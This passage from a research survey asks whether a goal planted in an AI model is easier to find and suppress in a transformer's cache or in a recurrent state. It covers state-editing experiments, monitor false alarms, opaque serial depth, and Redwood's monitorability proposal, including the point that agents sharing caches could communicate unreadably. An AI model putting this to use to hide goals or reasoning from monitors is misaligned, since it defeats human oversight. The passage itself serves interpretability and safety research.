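Recurrent states mix their contents, but those contents can still be readable, as the state lens showed when "Seattle" stayed at the top of its ranking through half a prompt. How readable they are depends on how strongly the model writes them. Suppose a layer keeps 99.9% of a number at every token, and other tokens keep adding or subtracting 1 at random. This noise settles at a typical size of about 22. An instruction that adds 1 once is too small to detect against this noise, while a goal that adds 1 at every token builds up to 1,000 and is easy to see. Real writes are neither random nor equal in size, but a goal that the model keeps renewing should be easier to detect than a request it stored once.

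Separating the contents may be harder in larger models. Young measured how closely the autoencoder's features matched the layers' writes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The typical score fell from 0.26 in the Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion weights to 0.15 in the 4-billion model and 0.09 in the 27-billion model. Larger models could mix their contents more thoroughly, or a training recipe chosen for the smallest model could simply suit the others less well.

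### How much the missing token labels matter

An investigator who has the text can rerun the model and calculate how much each token contributed to a layer's state. The state doesn't label these contributions, which matters when the investigator has the state but not the text.

An investigator who has the saved state but not the text can learn far more from a KV cache than from a recurrent state. A transformer's first-layer entries depend only on each token and its position. Anyone with the weights could compute the entry that each token in the vocabulary would produce at a position, compare it with the stored one, and recover the text token by token. They could then replay the text or search it for the instruction that set the goal. The same comparison should work on a hybrid's cache if the investigator goes through the tokens in order. A final Mamba state has no such sequence of entries,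 and for a long text it can't hold enough information to determine every token.

But the labels in a cache can mislead. They were accurate for the needle in Michalak and Abreu's test, where the information was in the needle's own entries. In Li's experiments with order statuses, much of the model's decision was in later entries, mostly at punctuation and line breaks. A goal is probably more like a decision than a fact the model has to quote. A cache would therefore show clearly where an instruction is in the text, but less clearly where the resulting goal is stored.

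### Damage from an edit, and goals that come back

Removing a goal direction also removes the part of every other stored vector that lies along it, so the effect on other contents depends on how much their directions overlap with the goal's. A vector with an overlap (cosine similarity) of 0.1 keeps 99.5% of its length, compared with 87% at 0.5 and 44% at 0.9. A state with hundreds of thousands of numbers has room for many directions that barely overlap, so damage is not inevitable. It is more likely to affect contents related to the goal. For example, removing "answer in French" might also affect the model's memory that the customer lives in Paris.

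Young's results show that precise edits can do little harm, but they may also achieve little. In one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B, deleting the writes that matched a large group of features raised the prediction loss by 0.005 bits per token, while random writes of the same size raised it by 0.226. Erasing a single feature made the word it promotes only about 11% less likely, and this head is one of many in the model.

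After an edit to a recurrent model's state, the weights can write the goal there again. Transformers share this weakness, since the weights of Loos and Eberle's German-speaking transformer would also write the goal back into its cache.

### Suppressing one instruction in three kinds of model

Suppose again that a user asks for answers only in French and then writes two hundred messages in English. An investigator wants to switch the model back to English without changing its weights.

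An investigator who has the full text can delete the request, translate or delete the French replies, and rerun the model on the rest, so the architecture makes almost no difference. The architectures differ when the investigator edits the carried state directly.

| | Transformer | Pure Mamba | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to edit | The request's keys and values in every layer, and all later entries that reflect it | The recurrent state of every layer, and the last few convolution inputs | The cache and all the recurrent states |
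| How often | Once, unless new text or the weights bring the instruction back | Once if the removal is complete, and again after any new write that favours French | As in Mamba, with the cache and the states edited at the same token |
| Which copy is likely to survive | The French replies, still in the cache | Whatever the estimated direction misses | The cache's copy, if only the states change |

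Even after the investigator recomputes the later entries in a transformer, the entries for the French replies would still make French more likely, and the model can read them whenever it writes a new answer.

In a pure Mamba model, earlier French replies affect the next answer only through the state, so a single edit at one token could remove the influence of the request and of all two hundred replies. This is the best argument that a bounded state makes suppression easier. An investigator could run the model on matched prompts asking for French and for English, subtract one average state from the other in every layer, and remove the resulting direction from the live state. Paulo and colleagues produced their French story about dogs by making the reverse edit once to RWKV-5's state.

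The edit is hard to get right. The state after two hundred replies differs greatly from the state after a one-line prompt, so a direction estimated from short prompts may fit it badly. If the edit covers only some of the layers, any lower layers it misses can pass the instruction back up through the residual stream. An edit that is too strong can also spoil the reply.

In a hybrid, editing only the recurrent state or only the cache would probably suppress a goal only partly. Afendulev and colleagues' two hybrids followed the language request mainly through the recurrent state, so editing that state might be enough to make them answer in English at first. But the cache would still contain the request. If the user asked what language they had agreed on, the model could answer "French", and that answer would then enter the recurrent state as part of the text. Editing only the cache would leave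 the recurrent state, which mainly directs the language, unchanged.

### How long a direct edit lasts

The effect of removing a trace can last, while a new push fades. Suppose the trace of an instruction has a size of 4 and the layer keeps 90% of it per token. Without an edit, it would be 3.6 at the next token and 3.24 at the one after. If the investigator subtracts exactly 4, the trace stays at zero until the layer writes more of it. If the investigator subtracts 6, the result is −2, a push away from French that also fades by 10% per token.

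This works because the update is linear in the state. For Gated DeltaNet, Young derives what happens to an edit when the text stays the same. With *M*ₜ for the difference between the edited and the unedited state:

*M*ₜ = *a*ₜ *M*ₜ₋₁ (*I* − βₜ *k*ₜ *k*ₜᵀ)

The layer's new writes are the same with and without the edit, so they cancel and don't appear in the formula. The retention factor *a*ₜ shrinks the difference at every token. The bracket removes the part of the difference stored under keys similar to the new one. If βₜ is 1 and there is no decay, a later key that overlaps by half with the edit's key leaves 75% of the difference that reading with the edit's key returned before, and an identical key leaves none.

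An investigator can therefore estimate how often to repeat an added push. Young's version of this formula leaves out the bracket, so it works best when later keys barely overlap with the edit. For the typical feature among the eight tested in Qwen3.5-0.8B, it explained 98% of the variation in how much an edit changed a word's score, but it didn't work for Mamba-2.

Young then used the formula to choose edits that would make particular words appear, and wrote each edit into the state at three consecutive tokens, at three times the normal write size. The words, which the model had originally ranked between 100th and 1,000th, then appeared in every continuation, up from a third before. The same kind of edit failed in Mamba-2. Paulo and colleagues had steered the states of Mamba and RWKV-5 two years earlier, although Young believes Young's work is the first reported steering of the state in a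 recurrent or hybrid layer. Making a word appear is much easier than stopping a model from pursuing an outcome by any available route.

### Finding a goal without suppressing it, and the reverse

A bounded state makes crude suppression easy. Setting every number in a Mamba model's state to zero removes any goal stored only there, even if the investigator doesn't know what the goal is. It also removes everything else the model remembers from the conversation, as clearing a transformer's cache would. Suppressing the goal while keeping the other memories requires finding the goal first.

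Finding a goal doesn't guarantee that anyone can suppress it. In the lens experiments on Claude, some concepts were easy to read but had no effect on some tasks, and Jiang showed that removing the direction a probe reads usually leaves the information in the model.

Searching for rare goals also produces many false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a hidden goal, and a monitor catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of ordinary conversations. Among 10,000 conversations, it would raise about 100 false alarms and usually one correct alarm. If each alarm triggered a reset of the state, about 100 users would lose their conversation's memory for every goal removed. A smaller state reduces the compute needed to run such a monitor, but doesn't make it more accurate.

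### Who holds which view

The clearest statement that recurrent networks are easier to interpret comes from Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in the comments on his forum post *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* In the post, he argues that current methods are making AI systems follow their developers' intentions, and cites the systems' mostly honest written reasoning as evidence. A commenter objected that future systems will probably be more recurrent and do less of their reasoning in text. Garriga-Alonso replied that recurrent networks aren't necessarily worse for interpretability and that he finds them easier to interpret than large language models, though he acknowledged that he was biased as one of the few people working on them. The commenter agreed that interpretability might become easier, but still said that losing readable reasoning would remove much of the present evidence for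 safety.

Garriga-Alonso co-wrote both of Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban studies, so his view is well informed but limited in how far it applies. The Sokoban network may be easier to interpret than a language model because it is small, does a single task and has a board-shaped state, and its recurrence may make little difference. He is also unusually optimistic about alignment in general. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that he left his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work.

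One participant in a forum discussion of Kimi K3 argued the opposite, that attention is easier to interpret than Mamba or Gated DeltaNet because its cache is already divided by token, while a recurrent layer stores everything in one matrix. A second participant was unsure which is easier, noting that researchers have worked far more on attention. The second participant added that the whole cache is a bottleneck in the way the residual stream is, but individual keys and values aren't. Neither cited an experiment comparing the interpretability of attention and recurrent layers.

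Kola Ayonrinde's 2024 article in The Gradient contains reasons to think a bounded state could make a goal easier to find and suppress, and reasons to think it could make this harder. Ayonrinde expected researchers to study Mamba by intervening on its hidden states, because these carry information between tokens. He also imagined people sharing libraries of saved states, such as one that had already processed twenty physics textbooks. Anyone who loaded such a state would also load any instructions it contained, with no text to inspect. He warned that long-term memory would bring back older worries about agents with their own goals, which had seemed less relevant to transformers with short contexts.

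Most of the published concern about recurrence is about a different question, namely whether people can follow a model's reasoning by reading its text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures for this reason. For *L* layers, *T* tokens and a width of *D*, they give the longest chain of hidden steps as roughly:

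transformer: *L* (log *T* + log *D*)

classic recurrent network: (*L* + *T*) log *D*

With 64 layers, 10,000 tokens and a width of 2,560, the recurrent network's chain of hidden computation is about 70 times as long as the transformer's, ignoring constant factors. If a model has a persistent memory that nobody can read, the chain has no length limit, because earlier hidden computation of any length could have produced the memory's contents.

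The formula for classic recurrent networks doesn't apply to Mamba. Redwood Research's paper on serial depth describes Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. DeltaNet adds somewhat more depth, and the paper calls the architectural changes that make Kimi K3 deeper "somewhat concerning". *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a forum post from the research group Aether, uses the word "neuralese" for reasoning in long, unreadable chains of recurrence. A commenter on the post adds that transformers also carry unreadable thinking in their activations through a whole reasoning trace, though only to the depth their layers allow.

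Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability*, published on September 10, 2026, asks AI companies to report regularly on how much hidden reasoning or communication their architectures allow, and to have outsiders verify the reports. The reports would cover internal models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. The proposal also asks companies to share evidence about how well people can monitor their models, have third parties run their own tests, and publish a policy on architectures that could allow much more hidden reasoning.

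The proposal takes no position on whether a goal is easier to find in a recurrent state than in a cache, and it isn't directed only at recurrent models. A footnote warns that agents sharing parts of their KV caches could communicate in ways people can't read, while adding very little serial depth. The appendix suggests auditing games, in which developers give a model a known form of misbehaviour and investigators try to identify the misbehaviour and the motive behind it. Running such a game on a transformer and a recurrent model of similar size would test this section's question much more directly than any experiment so far.

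Redwood Research's serial-depth paper discusses a Google DeepMind study in which researchers could often interpret the hidden states of DiffusionGemma, a language model that refines many tokens at once. Redwood Research considers such work worthwhile, but thinks reading internal states is unlikely to fully replace a readable chain of thought and expects this approach to become less effective as models grow.
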